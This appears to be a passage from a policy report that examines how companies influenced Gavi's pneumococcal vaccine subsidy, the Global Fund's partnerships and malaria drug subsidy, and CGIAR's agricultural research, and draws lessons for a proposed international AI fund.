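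Serum sold its vaccine for $2 a dose, according to *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)*. GSK and Pfizer had both bid the maximum $3.50 in the first two rounds of contracts. Their prices then fell slowly. Both companies' single-dose vials cost $3.40 a dose in 2013 and $3.05 in 2017, according to *Public Health Value of a Hypothetical Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine (PCV) Introduction*. Pfizer's price fell to $2.90 in 2019 with its four-dose vial.

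Under the scheme's formula, a small contract for 10 million doses a year carries a $75 million subsidy. Over ten years at $2 a dose, Serum would receive $275 million, including the subsidy. A company charging $3.50 would receive $425 million for the same number of doses, or $150 million more.

### Did the donors pay too much?

MSF argues that the subsidy raised two multinational companies' profits by more than was needed to get them to take part. Its evidence comes largely from evaluations that Gavi commissioned, which makes the charge harder to dismiss as advocacy.

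Dalberg's team read more than 440 documents, interviewed more than 50 people, and concluded that the people who set the price knew very little about the companies' costs. Consultants' estimates of the cost of making a dose ranged from less than $1.00 to more than $3.25, and estimates of the investment needed ranged from $50 million to $400 million. The companies knew their own figures but did not share them. In early talks they suggested prices of $10 to $20, and the designers couldn't tell whether those were firm demands or opening bids.

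Dalberg then modelled the companies' profits. It assumed that a drug company would invest only if it expected a return of 10 to 20 per cent a year. In most of its scenarios, the companies earned at least that much. Pfizer would probably earn more than 20 per cent if demand reached the forecast, since it had invested only about $100 million to $150 million and stood to receive more than $500 million in subsidy. GSK had invested more, so its return might be within the range or above it. A company that could make a dose for $1.50 might have earned a satisfactory return by selling it for $3.50 without any subsidy.

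A rougher calculation supports the same conclusion. The subsidy was supposed to cover the cost of building production capacity. If GSK and Pfizer spent $500 million on capacity and the $1.238 billion arrived five years later on average, they would have earned about 20 per cent a year from the subsidy alone ($500 million × 1.2⁵ = $1.244 billion). They would also have kept any profit on the basic price. The timing is a guess, and the calculation ignores fixed running costs, which could have reduced the return considerably.

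None of this proves that the companies talked the donors into overpaying. The group that recommended the price had four outside economic experts and seven people from Gavi, UNICEF and the World Bank. Only one member of that group or the wider panel of economic experts had worked in the vaccine industry. Contact with the manufacturers during price-setting was limited to a few discussions and briefings. Dalberg and MSF both thought the designers would have done better with more people who knew the industry, because such people might have realised that a lower price would work.

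The companies had leverage because they were hard to replace. They were the only two that could supply the vaccine soon, and nobody else knew what it cost. In the previous section's formula for leverage, the fraction that the buyer could replace stayed close to zero for a decade. Even a committee with no companies on it could still end up paying whatever price it feared they might demand.

The designers had reasons to set a generous price. Dalberg quotes a member of the price-setting group who called the possible losses "very asymmetric". If the price was a dollar too high, the donors would waste some money, but if it was too low, millions of children might go without the vaccine. The designers also expected to have only one chance to set the price, because they had decided to announce it instead of negotiating. They chose this approach to test a genuine market mechanism and to avoid appearing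 to favour one company. The appearance of favouritism was a real concern because GSK is British and the United Kingdom had pledged almost a third of the money.

They also wanted two suppliers, so that a problem at one factory would not stop vaccination everywhere. People involved believed that one company's production costs might be up to two-thirds lower than the other's, but both would be paid under the same cap. Dalberg estimates that attracting the more expensive company raised the cap by 30 to 40 per cent, which implies that a cap for the cheaper company alone would have been about $2.50 to $2.70 a dose. Over 2 billion doses, the second supplier cost between $1.6 billion and $2 billion, more than the donor subsidy.

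Given those aims, Dalberg judged the $3.50 cap reasonable. In its model, a company that spent $3 to make each dose had only a 60 per cent chance of breaking even at that price, so a lower cap might well have driven it away. The price was also far below the $20 that a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries paid in 2010 and the $92 that the American public sector paid.

That defence justifies a high starting price better than keeping the price high for ten years. The designers had considered a price cap that started high and fell later, but rejected it partly because a cheaper supplier might not arrive in time. Dalberg also thought they could have negotiated separately with each company, as the 2005 plan had suggested for vaccines that were nearly ready. Gavi's later deals support this view. In 2012 two makers of rotavirus vaccine cut their prices by two-thirds after UNICEF agreed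 to pay for some doses in advance. In 2013 a guaranteed order brought an Indian company's five-in-one childhood vaccine down to $1.19 a dose, compared with an average price of $2.17 the year before. The pneumococcal vaccine had a different market, so its price might not have fallen as far.

The best-supported criticism is that Gavi gave new suppliers too little help. MSF points out that the scheme included no plan to transfer technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The designers also decided not to limit any company's share of the subsidy, because they worried that limits would discourage companies from competing for a larger market. But with ten-year contracts and only two suppliers, the early companies could take most of the money before a rival was ready. Assuming a third supplier would arrive in 2017, Dalberg expected only 29 per cent of the doses to still be available by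 then.

Documents from 2006 and 2007 called for the scheme to "engage emerging as well as multinational manufacturers", but the objectives in its later annual reports did not mention emerging manufacturers. Carpenter and Moss would look for this kind of shift towards established companies in a case of capture. They would also want evidence that those companies had sought the change, and Dalberg does not report any. Its interviews suggest that the shift may instead have happened because the designers' first priority was to get vaccine to children quickly, and only the established companies could do that.

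Gavi seems to have learned from the experience. Its newer subsidy for vaccine makers in Africa limits total payments to $300 million for each category of vaccine, so one popular vaccine could not use up the whole budget. One company might still dominate a category.

### Who wanted new vaccines?

Gavi spent $4 billion on the pneumococcal vaccine between 2009 and 2020, more than on any other vaccine, according to Stop Pneumonia's *The promise of reduced dose pneumococcal vaccination for children*. Between 2016 and 2020 it accounted for about 43 per cent of Gavi's spending on vaccines. This spending does not show that the vaccine was a bad choice, because pneumonia was the leading infectious killer of young children.

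A committee of 13 experts, eight of them representing developing countries, had picked the disease in early 2006. The committee had to meet a deadline set by a G8 summit, so it was formed, heard evidence and made its decision within seven weeks. Some of Dalberg's interviewees thought the rush had unintentionally favoured diseases with vaccines in late-stage research, since those had more and better data. Companies could have affected the choice this way without lobbying. They had already invested in pneumococcal vaccines that they could sell at high prices in rich countries, so the evidence was ready when the committee asked for it. MSF argues that pneumococcus was therefore a poor test of a scheme meant to encourage research, because a vaccine already existed and the main problem was its price.

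The vaccine specification shows little sign that companies wrote it to suit themselves. It excluded the vaccine Wyeth was already selling, which lacked two of the three most common strains in Africa. GSK and Pfizer had settled the designs of their newer vaccines before WHO approved the specification in 2007, and both vaccines met it easily. Some critics said the list of required strains would shut out smaller regional producers. The Brazilian institute Butantan had worried that one of the strains would needlessly complicate a vaccine meant for Brazil. But it later redirected its work towards a vaccine for Africa that would include all the required strains. The Indian manufacturers told Dalberg they were aiming at Gavi's whole market anyway.

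Gavi's preference for new vaccines is older than this deal. In 1998 the World Bank convened the heads of vaccine companies, international organisations, foundations and non-governmental groups to discuss why childhood vaccination had stalled. Klabbers recounts that an industry representative asked why companies should invest hundreds of millions of dollars in an AIDS vaccine when nobody was buying existing vaccines for poor countries. Participants concluded that the best response was to increase the use of new and neglected vaccines. Companies therefore had a voice in deciding what problem Gavi should solve before Gavi had a board with seats for them.

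The Gates Foundation's money turned the idea for Gavi into an organisation, and the foundation had its own reasons for favouring vaccines. Klabbers says that Bill and Melinda Gates wanted measurable results, and that many writers describe the foundation as preferring technological solutions. Vaccines suit that preference because a fund can count the doses it buys, whereas the contribution of a better-trained nurse or a more reliable district office is harder to measure. A vaccine company and a foundation that wanted measurable results could support the same grant without any agreement between them.

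Donor governments had other motives. According to Dalberg, the subsidy scheme became a serious prospect when Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, backed it in 2005. Finance ministries liked it as an economic solution to a failing market, and Italy's finance minister personally persuaded Russia to join. Russia and Canada had never given to Gavi before, and interviewees said the two countries' combined $280 million would not otherwise have gone to global health. That weakens the argument that this part of the subsidy took money from clinics, but it does not apply to the billions that Gavi later paid from its own budget.

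The Gates Foundation gave only 3 per cent of the $1.5 billion, but Dalberg names it, Italy and Canada as the three donors that kept the project going. GSK and Pfizer contributed none of the money.

Some evidence suggests that delivery needed more attention. By the end of 2012, 14 countries had delayed introducing the vaccine. Gavi's staff attributed nine of the delays solely to problems within the country, such as political changes or a lack of refrigeration, training or transport. They attributed two to vaccine shortages and three to both. MSF describes a more serious supply problem between 2012 and 2014, with shortages of up to 29 million doses that delayed 23 introductions. The counts cover different periods, and Gavi's staff had a reason to emphasise causes outside their control, but more vaccine alone would not have been enough in countries that couldn't keep it cold.

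By 2012, 51 countries had applied for Gavi's support to introduce the vaccine, but they would pay so little of its price that their applications are weak evidence of their priorities. Suppose a country vaccinated a million babies a year with three doses each. At 20 cents a dose, it would pay $600,000, while Gavi would pay $9.9 million towards the basic price. A health minister might gladly accept this offer, even if they would have spent half of the $10.5 million on clinics had they received it as cash. Donors had limited the minister's options by deciding what to subsidise. Requests to an AI fund would be hard to interpret for the same reason if it offered countries computing almost free but asked them to pay for their own regulators.

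Gavi later gave more weight to delivery. Its strategy for 2016 to 2020 focused on reaching more children, strengthening health systems and helping countries sustain their programmes. Under that strategy, Gavi also formed more partnerships with companies, including for drone deliveries, digital vaccination cards and text-message reminders. Klabbers found too little evidence to tell whether those partnerships had helped Gavi's main work. Some companies said that working with Gavi had raised their profile and might help them enter new markets.

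### After the subsidy ended

The subsidy scheme closed in 2020, but contracts under it run until 2029. After it closed, Pfizer and GSK still had about 80 per cent of the pneumococcal vaccine market, according to a WHO market report cited by Stop Pneumonia. The scheme helped to create this advantage, but it is uncertain how much of it Gavi caused, because both companies already had vaccines close to market and earned most of their revenue in richer countries.

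UNICEF's option to refuse doses lets Gavi weaken that advantage, but only if another company can make enough cheaper vaccine to replace them. Dalberg also doubted whether refusing doses for this purpose would be in the spirit of the contracts, since Gavi had presented the option mainly as protection against low demand.

Western companies have much less of a hold over Gavi's other vaccines. *Participation pathways in global vaccine partnerships and their implications for immunization systems* reports that India makes about 60 per cent of the vaccines bought through Gavi. Gavi's buying power helped Indian companies grow, and the Gates Foundation paid for technical help for at least one of them. Manufacturers have also become more willing to cut prices. According to Gavi, they announced savings of up to $200 million for Gavi-supported programmes at a fundraising summit in June 2025. Under a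 later deal, Gavi is paying in advance to bring the price of a malaria vaccine down to $2.99 a dose. UNICEF USA expects this to save up to $90 million, enough for more than 30 million extra doses.

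## How much say did companies gain in the Global Fund?

Companies have one of the 20 votes on the Global Fund's board and supply a small part of its money. Campaigners and researchers have closely examined its dealings with Heineken, Coca-Cola and the makers of malaria drugs, but have not produced good evidence that any of these companies changed which programmes the Fund pays for. Companies have had more power over the Fund by owning medicines it needs, but that power has shrunk where the Fund could buy from rivals.

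### One vote in twenty

Companies hold one of the 20 voting seats on the Global Fund's 28-seat board, according to the Fund's *Constituencies*. Theirs is one of ten seats for donors. Governments hold eight of the others and private foundations hold one. The remaining ten voting seats are for "implementers", the countries and groups that carry out the programmes. Groups of governments hold seven of these, and non-governmental organisations and communities affected by the diseases hold three. WHO and the World Bank attend without a vote.

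The board tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, a motion needs a two-thirds majority in each bloc, which means seven of the ten members in each if all are present. The company member would therefore need three allies in the donor bloc to block a proposal, and the donors can't pass anything without support from the implementers.

Companies have 5 per cent of the votes at the Global Fund, slightly less than vaccine makers have at Gavi, but some recipient countries have less. African Constituencies, which speaks for African members, complains that the continent receives more than 70 per cent of the Fund's money but has only two votes. Twenty-four countries in West and Central Africa share one of those votes, so together they have the same voting power as the private sector.

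Governments have supplied more than nine-tenths of the Fund's money. Most of the rest has come from the Gates Foundation, which pledged $912 million in the 2025 fundraising round, about 8 per cent of the initial total of $11.34 billion. Companies have therefore given less than 5 per cent of the Fund's cash. Giving more wouldn't necessarily get them more votes, because they share one seat. Aidspan, which monitors the Fund, describes a plan to set thresholds at which a donor could have a seat to itself, but only for large public donors.

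National committees called country coordinating mechanisms, not the board, write the grant proposals. The Technical Review Panel, a group of independent specialists in health, development and finance, then evaluates each proposal. A company that wanted the Fund to pay for its product would have to persuade both the national committee and the panel, so its board seat would be of limited use.

The United Nations presents this arrangement as a model for AI. It suggests national committees to plan AI capacity, an independent panel with AI expertise, payments tied to milestones, and a board with "balanced representation". But its outline for the AI fund's steering committee doesn't reserve half the votes for recipients or give companies and foundations separate seats. Without those two rules, developers could have much more say in an AI fund than companies have in the Global Fund.

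### Heineken

In January 2018, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the Global Fund announced a partnership with Heineken, the world's second-largest brewer. GBH's *Global Fund Pounded For Partnering With Heineken* (2018) reports that the company was to provide expertise in forecasting demand, checking quality during shipment, managing data and planning deliveries. Heineken also offered its marketing skills to help the Fund reach people whom health services often miss. The company had 45 breweries in Africa, one of its fastest-growing markets.

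Three campaign groups quickly asked the Fund to end its deal with Heineken. Their open letter, reported in The Citizen's *Health NGOs slam Global Fund partnership with Heineken*, warned of conflicts of interest. Alcohol makes HIV and tuberculosis more likely to spread, and one part of Heineken could be helping a health ministry deliver medicines while another fought it over alcohol limits. Katie Dain of the NCD Alliance, a coalition focused on non-communicable diseases, said the partnership gave the industry a "halo effect". *The Lancet*, a medical journal, also urged the Fund to end the partnership.

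The Fund replied that it had fully vetted the partnership and that it couldn't meet its 2030 targets with "business-as-usual". John Norris of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, thought health advocates would do better to engage with the beer industry than to shun it. He pointed out that many respectable charities began with money that robber barons had made in unsavoury ways.

Leung and Casswell (2026), in *United Nations Partnerships With the Alcohol Industry*, searched the websites of 57 UN-affiliated bodies and 18 large alcohol companies. They cite a UN agency's evaluation, which found that a partnership on the environment had helped the brewer Carlsberg keep its "licence to operate". The drinks company Diageo told its shareholders that its engagement with governments and others helped to "shape more balanced regulatory outcomes". These are good evidence of what alcohol companies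 want from such deals, but the study didn't test whether any government weakened its alcohol rules as a result.

The Global Fund halted its Heineken deal over a different issue, the treatment of women who promoted the company's beer. On 23 March 2018 a Dutch newspaper reported that Heineken used women to promote its beer in ten African countries and that they often faced unwanted intimacies, abuse or prostitution at work. Six days later the Global Fund (2018) suspended the partnership until Heineken took "appropriate action". Garmaise (2018), in *Global Fund suspends partnership with Heineken*, quotes a message to the board in which Peter Sands, the Fund's executive director, said acting now would put the Fund "on the front foot". Sands also said the partnership could resume if Heineken dealt with the problem.

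The Fund did not answer the objections about alcohol. Critics thought Sands had found a way to save face, and the NCD Alliance's *Statement on the suspension of the Global Fund-Heineken partnership* (2018) urged the Fund to end the relationship permanently. Leung and Casswell still describe the partnership as suspended.

The partnership lasted about two months, too short to affect the Fund's grants. It was also easy to stop, because no ministry had come to rely on Heineken. The Fund had vetted and approved the deal, and it took a journalist and a public campaign to undo it. *Tackling NCDs* reports that opposition from civil society and some donor governments had forced the Fund to end earlier partnerships with alcohol companies. An AI fund might get less help of this kind, since few campaigners are likely to notice an unsuitable cloud computing contract.

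### Coca-Cola and Project Last Mile

Coca-Cola's partnership with the Fund has lasted much longer. In 2009 the Fund and the Gates Foundation asked the company how it sold drinks in places where clinics ran out of medicine. This led to Project Last Mile, which shares Coca-Cola's knowledge of distribution and marketing with African health ministries. The Global Fund's *Partnering for Health*, the project's own account of its first decade, reports 35 projects in 12 countries and more than $30 million raised from the partners.

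Coca-Cola paid the salary of a full-time project manager and let staff at its local bottlers advise their government counterparts. The Coca-Cola Foundation and the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) provided the core funding. In Tanzania, where the work began in 2010, consultants adapted the company's methods for the Medical Stores Department, the public body that buys and delivers the country's medicines. The department began holding regular planning meetings across its units, appointed staff to forecast demand, and designed a new performance management system.

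*Process evaluation of knowledge transfer across industries* (Linnander, Yuan and colleagues, 2017) draws on 70 interviews about the Tanzanian project, held between 2011 and 2014. Staff at the Medical Stores Department said that they now communicated better and tried to prevent shortages. They had been sceptical at first, and one called delivering medicine to a village "a completely different animal" from delivering Coke. Their scepticism was partly justified, because Coca-Cola can ignore places where it would lose money, and so it knew little about some of the most remote areas, which the department has to serve.

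The evaluation can't show whether more medicine reached patients, because the team didn't measure the department's performance. It also has a conflict of interest because Coca-Cola paid for it. The Yale University team discussed this risk openly, used researchers from several disciplines and looked for other explanations of what they heard. They showed the manuscript to all the partners before publication and say they changed none of the findings. Even so, the evidence on sponsorship in medicine is a reason to want a second evaluation that Coca-Cola didn't fund.

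A later Yale study, *Expansion of a national differentiated service delivery model* (Liu, Christie and colleagues, 2021), followed a South African scheme that lets patients with HIV and other chronic conditions collect their medicine near home or work. Project Last Mile had advised the scheme since 2016, with money from USAID. Between March 2016 and October 2019, the number of pick-up points outside public clinics rose from 164 to 2,037. About 2.07 million patients were using the scheme by then, and 734,005 of them collected their medicine from these outside points.

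Those figures describe the growth of a government programme that was two years old when Project Last Mile arrived. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can say how fast the programme would have grown without the advice. Liu and colleagues also didn't assess patients' health.

*Partnering for Health* says that Coca-Cola gets no direct commercial benefit. Erika Linnander, who led the Tanzanian evaluation, told GBH that the company may gain "goodwill and branding". She was comfortable with this because the project dealt with supply chains, but said she would feel very differently about a nutrition project.

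But the goodwill could also affect nutrition policy. Health ministries that take Coca-Cola's advice on deliveries may also have to advise their governments on whether to tax sugary drinks. An official in Eswatini's health ministry wrote in *Partnering for Health* that the partnership seemed "a natural fit", partly because Coca-Cola contributes so much to the national economy. The published evaluations of the project in Tanzania and South Africa didn't examine policy on sugary drinks, so the most plausible form of company influence in Project Last Mile remains untested. Researchers could test it by comparing such policies in the 12 countries with those in similar countries that had no project.

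The project seems not to have made ministries dependent on Coca-Cola. Tanzania's Medical Stores Department could keep holding planning meetings and using better delivery routes if the company left. Similarly, teaching a government to manage its own computing would be less likely to make it dependent on an AI developer than giving it computing credits, which run out.

### A subsidy for malaria drugs

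The Affordable Medicines Facility for malaria (AMFm) involved far more money. Many Africans with a fever buy medicine from a shop or pharmacy. In 2010 the best treatments, artemisinin-based combination therapies (ACTs), often cost several dollars there, and people bought older, cheaper drugs that worked less well. Some shops also sold artemisinin by itself, and taking it alone can make malaria parasites resistant. Through the AMFm, the Global Fund subsidised ACTs that met its quality standards, whoever sold them.

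Akulayi, Alum and colleagues (2017), in *What happened to anti-malarial markets after the Affordable Medicines Facility-malaria pilot*, explain how the money moved:

1. An agent working for the Fund negotiated maximum prices with the manufacturers.
2. When an approved importer ordered ACTs, the Fund paid the manufacturer most of the price. The target was 95 per cent, so for a treatment priced at $1 the Fund would pay 95 cents and the importer 5 cents.
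3. The importer sold the drugs on to wholesalers and shops. The packets carried a green leaf logo.
4. Advertising, training for shopkeepers and recommended retail prices encouraged shops to pass the saving on to patients.

By November 2012 the scheme had subsidised nearly 320 million treatments in eight countries, according to the Global Fund (2012). Unitaid, the British and Canadian governments and the Gates Foundation had contributed $336 million, or about $1.05 a treatment. Up to $127 million more came from existing malaria grants, to pay for advertising, training and other support. For each dollar of subsidy, countries therefore used as much as 38 cents of grant money that they might have spent on something else. Public and charitable donors caused this shift in spending, though drug companies benefited from it.

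The main evaluation, *Effect of the Affordable Medicines Facility--malaria (AMFm)* (Tougher, Ye and colleagues, 2012), surveyed a nationally representative sample of outlets that stocked malaria drugs in seven countries, before the subsidised ACTs arrived and again 6 to 15 months after. It counted Zanzibar separately from mainland Tanzania, making eight pilots. In six pilots, the share of outlets stocking approved ACTs rose by 26 to 52 percentage points, and the drugs' market share rose by 16 to 40 points. Results were much weaker in the other two, Madagascar and Niger.

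*Independent Evaluation (IE) of Phase 1 of the Affordable Medicines Facility* (Tougher and Hanson, 2012) gives the figures for each pilot. The prices are medians for one adult treatment from private sellers, and the last column covers public and private outlets together.

| Pilot | Price before | Price after | Rise in share of outlets stocking approved ACTs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
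| Ghana | $3.42 | $1.13 | 52 |
| Kenya | $2.63 | $0.58 | 35 |
| Madagascar | $0.14 | $0.60 | 5 |
| Niger | $2.47 | $1.19 | 10 |
| Nigeria | $4.47 | $1.48 | 26 |
| Tanzania (mainland) | $5.28 | $0.94 | 44 |
| Uganda | $2.79 | $1.96 | 46 |
| Zanzibar | $5.99 | $1.17 | 39 |

Shopkeepers didn't keep most of the subsidy. Except in Zanzibar (100 per cent) and Uganda (133 per cent), the typical retail mark-up on the subsidised drugs was under 70 per cent, which the evaluators considered reasonable. Before-and-after surveys can't rule out other causes, but the evaluators found nothing else likely to have changed private markets so much in a few months.

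The evaluation didn't assess illness or deaths. One of its benchmarks was a rise in the share of feverish children who received an ACT, but the results table has no figure for this in any pilot. None of the benchmarks measured what manufacturers earned, so readers can't tell from them whether the donors overpaid. The Global Fund commissioned and paid for the evaluation, with extra money from the Gates Foundation, and both had helped to run or finance the scheme.

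Overuse of malaria drugs was a serious concern. A drug company earns as much when its malaria drug goes to someone with flu as when it goes to someone with malaria, and few shops could tell which customers had malaria. After the subsidy began, only 4 per cent of private sellers in Ghana and Nigeria that stocked malaria drugs had a malaria test. *Global Fund Board Approves Modification of AMFm* (Wafula, 2012) cites an estimate by the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity, that more than 400 million malaria treatments from private sellers had gone to people without malaria. Much of this overuse would have happened without the subsidy, since people were buying malaria drugs for fevers long before it began.

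The Fund at first approved orders on demand, but in the second half of 2011 it started to ration them, which limited how much the manufacturers could sell. It approved 90 per cent of private importers' orders in mainland Tanzania, but only 27 per cent in Ghana and 24 per cent in Nigeria.

In November 2012 the board voted to end the AMFm as a separate programme after a transition year. Countries could still subsidise ACTs in shops, but would have to pay from their ordinary malaria grants. Wafula describes this as a compromise between keeping the scheme and scrapping it. The United States had refused to pay for the subsidy, and other board members worried about treating people who didn't have malaria. According to Devex's *The Global Fund's decision*, supporters feared that without its own funding the AMFm would die out in most countries.

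Drug companies had good reason to prefer a separate fund that could buy only their kind of product. The board voted unanimously to end this separate fund, so the private sector's member didn't vote against it. This is some of the best evidence that companies didn't control the Global Fund's priorities, but it isn't conclusive, because they may have accepted the compromise to avoid losing the subsidy altogether.

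Ghana, Kenya, Madagascar, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda kept the subsidy going. That suggests their governments valued it even when it competed with other uses of their grants, although most made it less generous. Kenya cut it to 70 per cent of the price in 2013, and Uganda cut it to 50 per cent for adult treatments in 2014 before raising it to 70 per cent.

The results by 2015 were mixed. Akulayi and colleagues found that in Kenya, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda, approved ACTs were at least as easy to find in private shops as during the pilot. Prices held steady or fell further in Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda, but rose in Kenya and Madagascar. In Madagascar, only 11 per cent of private sellers had the drugs, even though the government had kept the subsidy at 95 per cent.

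### How rival suppliers lowered prices

While countries were cutting the subsidy, the Fund was also paying less for the drugs. Its purchasing department replaced the negotiated maximum prices with a tender in which manufacturers bid against each other. Akulayi and colleagues report, based on information from the Fund, that prices fell by about 30 per cent. A treatment that had cost $1 would then cost 70 cents. At Kenya's 70 per cent subsidy, the Fund would pay 49 cents instead of 95, and the importer would pay 21 cents instead of 5. Without the tender, the importer would have paid 30 cents.

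The 30 per cent figure comes from the buyer, and other changes in the market may have contributed to it. It still fits what happened at Gavi, where the only two suppliers of the pneumonia vaccine both charged the maximum price.

HIV medicines are the best-known example of competition from generics, which are copies made by companies other than the drug's developer. In 2000, a year of combination treatment cost more than $10,000 a person. The Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 in 2001, and by 2023 the Global Fund could buy a newer combination for less than $45. Large pooled orders helped by giving several generic makers a reason to build big factories, but they wouldn't have helped much if patents had left the Fund with one seller.

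Pooled buying can also reduce competition. Suppose three companies make a drug and the lowest bidder wins the whole order. The other two might stop making it, and the winner could then raise its price in the next round. The board considered this risk in July 2026, when it approved a policy for orders that governments and others pay for with their own money on wambo.org, the Fund's online purchasing platform. According to the Global Fund's *Decision Points for the 55th Board Meeting* (2026), staff had to return in October with detailed safeguards against "market distortion and supplier concentration".

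Companies may be able to gain influence over this new arrangement by helping to fund it. The Fund plans to meet some of the start-up costs with earmarked money from the private sector until fees from buyers can cover them. The board's decision doesn't name the contributors. A bank's contribution would raise few problems, but a drug maker would be helping to fund the purchasing service that chooses between it and its competitors.

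Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection, shows how much power the owner of a new drug still has. Its maker, Gilead, set an American list price of about $28,000 a year. In October 2024 the company gave six generic manufacturers royalty-free licences to supply 120 mostly poorer countries. The Global Fund agreed in July 2025 to buy Gilead's own version for up to two million people over three years, and the first African deliveries arrived that November. In September 2025 the Gates Foundation, Unitaid and others announced deals with two of the licensed companies, Hetero and Dr. Reddy's, for generic versions at about $40 a year from 2027.

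Poorer countries therefore expected generics within a few years of the drug's approval, instead of waiting a decade or more. But Gilead chose which countries the licences would cover, and left out Brazil and several other middle-income countries where it had tested the drug. The Global Fund's voting rules gave recipient governments no say in that decision.

None of the evaluations tested whether companies had changed the balance of the Fund's grants. To find out, researchers would need to compare what national committees asked for with what the Fund approved, before and after a company became involved. They would also need to know what the committees had considered but left out, because a company could influence a request before the Technical Review Panel saw it.

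## What did company partnerships change in public agricultural research?

Partnerships with seed and chemical companies gave CGIAR's public research centres access to genes and techniques that the companies owned, and the companies could set some of the terms for using them. Cases where companies changed what CGIAR as a whole studied are harder to find. Governments and foundations had more influence over that because they paid for most of the work.

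### Why the centres wanted partners

In CGIAR's early years, its scientists worked with each country's public research bodies to give farmers new crop varieties for free. Jefferson's *When Public Goods Go Private* describes how this model came under pressure from the 1980s. Scientists learned to move individual genes into crops, new laws let companies own more of the results, and governments became less willing to pay for public research. Companies also had bigger budgets. Monsanto and Syngenta, two of the largest seed companies, each spent about $800 million a year on agricultural research in the 2000s, according to IPBES's *International Assessment of Agricultural Science and Technology for Development*. The 15 CGIAR centres together spent less than $500 million.

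A centre that wanted a patented gene could ask the owner for a licence, look for an unpatented gene with a similar function, or do without. In 1998 a CGIAR panel failed to agree on how the centres should deal with patents. Its chairman had managed patents for a seed company, and its members included people from Monsanto and the seed trade. Some of the panel wanted the centres to make full use of patents. They were "gravely concerned" by the idea that CGIAR should speak for the poor, because they thought doing so would divide the network's supporters. Others wanted the centres to oppose patents on plants and animals and to work only on technologies that companies neglected. CGIAR eventually took a position between the two. It accepted that patents would remain, and in 2012 it adopted a policy that lets centres use them when doing so serves poor farmers.

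The centres have rarely sought patents of their own. They filed 52 applications between 2012 and 2021, several of them for the same invention, and only three had succeeded by 2022. They have used limited exclusivity agreements far more often. These give a partner the sole right to sell a CGIAR product, limited by time, area or purpose. The centres signed 302 over the same ten years, 273 of them from 2017 onwards. Most were between seed companies and the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT), one of the largest CGIAR centres.

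A small seed company might not pay to multiply and advertise a new maize variety if a rival could sell the same one a year later. The sole rights in these agreements give it a reason to invest, but they leave farmers in its area with only one seller of that variety. CGIAR's rules keep the product available for public research and in food emergencies.

Jefferson concludes that the chance to own inventions did not substantially change the centres' research agendas or earn them much money. Jefferson bases this mainly on policy documents and annual reports. A stronger test would compare the projects centres chose before and after they began working with a company.

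### The row over the Syngenta Foundation

In 1995 CGIAR set up two advisory committees, one for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and one for companies. Bezanson, Narain and Prante (2004), in *Independent Evaluation of the Partnership Committees of the CGIAR*, reviewed how both had worked. Narain ran an environmental research group in Delhi and Prante had been chief executive of an agrochemical company, so the team included someone from each side. They heard from 70 of the 129 people they approached.

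The NGO committee had warned in 1997 that CGIAR would be in a weak position when dealing with companies that had billion-dollar research budgets. The dispute peaked at CGIAR's 2002 annual meeting in Manila, when CGIAR admitted the Syngenta Foundation for Sustainable Agriculture, which Syngenta had created a year earlier. Ian Johnson, CGIAR's chair, said the new members would bring more resources, according to GMWatch's *Food scientists face farmer anger*. The campaign group GRAIN objected in *NGO Committee shuns the CGIAR* that CGIAR had announced the decision without discussing it internally, and that it surprised even some members.

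Farmers' groups at the meeting called on the NGO committee to resign. The committee instead froze its relationship with CGIAR, stopped taking CGIAR's money and gave up its seat on the executive council. Besides complaining about the foundation, it accused CGIAR of promoting genetic engineering and of failing to back a halt to genetically modified (GM) crops in the regions where the crop species first evolved. The committee's members later disagreed about the freeze. Some thought the committee had been a charade, while one thought it had withdrawn just as CGIAR was starting to reform.

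The companies' committee seems to have had little power. Most of its members were senior executives, and few could name a concrete success when Bezanson and colleagues asked for one. In 1999 its chairman complained that CGIAR had not consulted the committee before issuing a statement on "terminator technology", which makes a crop's seeds sterile so that farmers can't replant them. He said it was the second time this had happened. The committee itself had advised CGIAR in 1997 that partnerships should follow CGIAR's agenda, not the companies'.

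Bezanson and colleagues found more signs of influence from NGOs than from companies. They thought NGO pressure had contributed to CGIAR's growing attention to the environment and to farmers' traditional knowledge. The NGO committee, which walked out, may therefore have changed CGIAR's research more than the companies' committee did. But the companies could point to one promising result, their part in the talks that led to the African Agricultural Technology Foundation (AATF), which later arranged for Monsanto to donate genes for African maize.

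### How governments' earmarks changed the research

While campaigners and companies argued over seats, CGIAR's main donors were changing its research by earmarking more of their money. The World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* (2003), which summarises a review by the Bank's evaluation department, reports that earmarked money rose from 36 per cent of CGIAR's funding in 1992 to 57 per cent in 2001. Over the same period, spending on research to raise farm productivity, such as plant breeding, fell by 6.5 per cent a year after inflation, or about 45 per cent in total. Spending on policy and environmental research rose by 3.1 per cent a year, or about 32 per cent in total.

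The World Bank's own money made the shift worse. Until the mid-1990s, the Bank had used its contribution to fill gaps between what CGIAR's independent scientists recommended and what other donors would pay for. After a funding crisis, it began to match whatever other donors gave. A simplified example shows why this matters:

- The scientists recommend $25 million for plant breeding and $25 million for environmental work.
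- Other donors give $10 million for breeding and $30 million for environmental work, and the Bank has $10 million to add.
- If the Bank fills gaps, all its money goes to breeding, and the totals are $20 million and $30 million.
- If the Bank matches other donors in proportion, breeding gets $2.5 million of its money and environmental work gets $7.5 million. The totals are then $12.5 million and $37.5 million.

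Matching therefore lets donors steer money they did not give, as Unilever did on a much smaller scale at Gavi. An AI fund that promised to match developers' gifts would have the same problem.

The evaluators attributed the shift to donor-country voters' dislike of the high-yield farming that CGIAR had promoted, the growth of environmentalism, and poorer countries' failure to invest in their own research. They did not blame companies. Some of the change was a sensible response to the damage intensive farming had done to soil and water, and several panels of outside experts had urged CGIAR to take on environmental work. The Bank's management agreed that earmarking had drawn some centres away from their core research, but thought it too sweeping to say that CGIAR had become "less focused". Without the earmarks, the centres would probably have done more plant breeding, though some of the move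 towards environmental work would have happened anyway.

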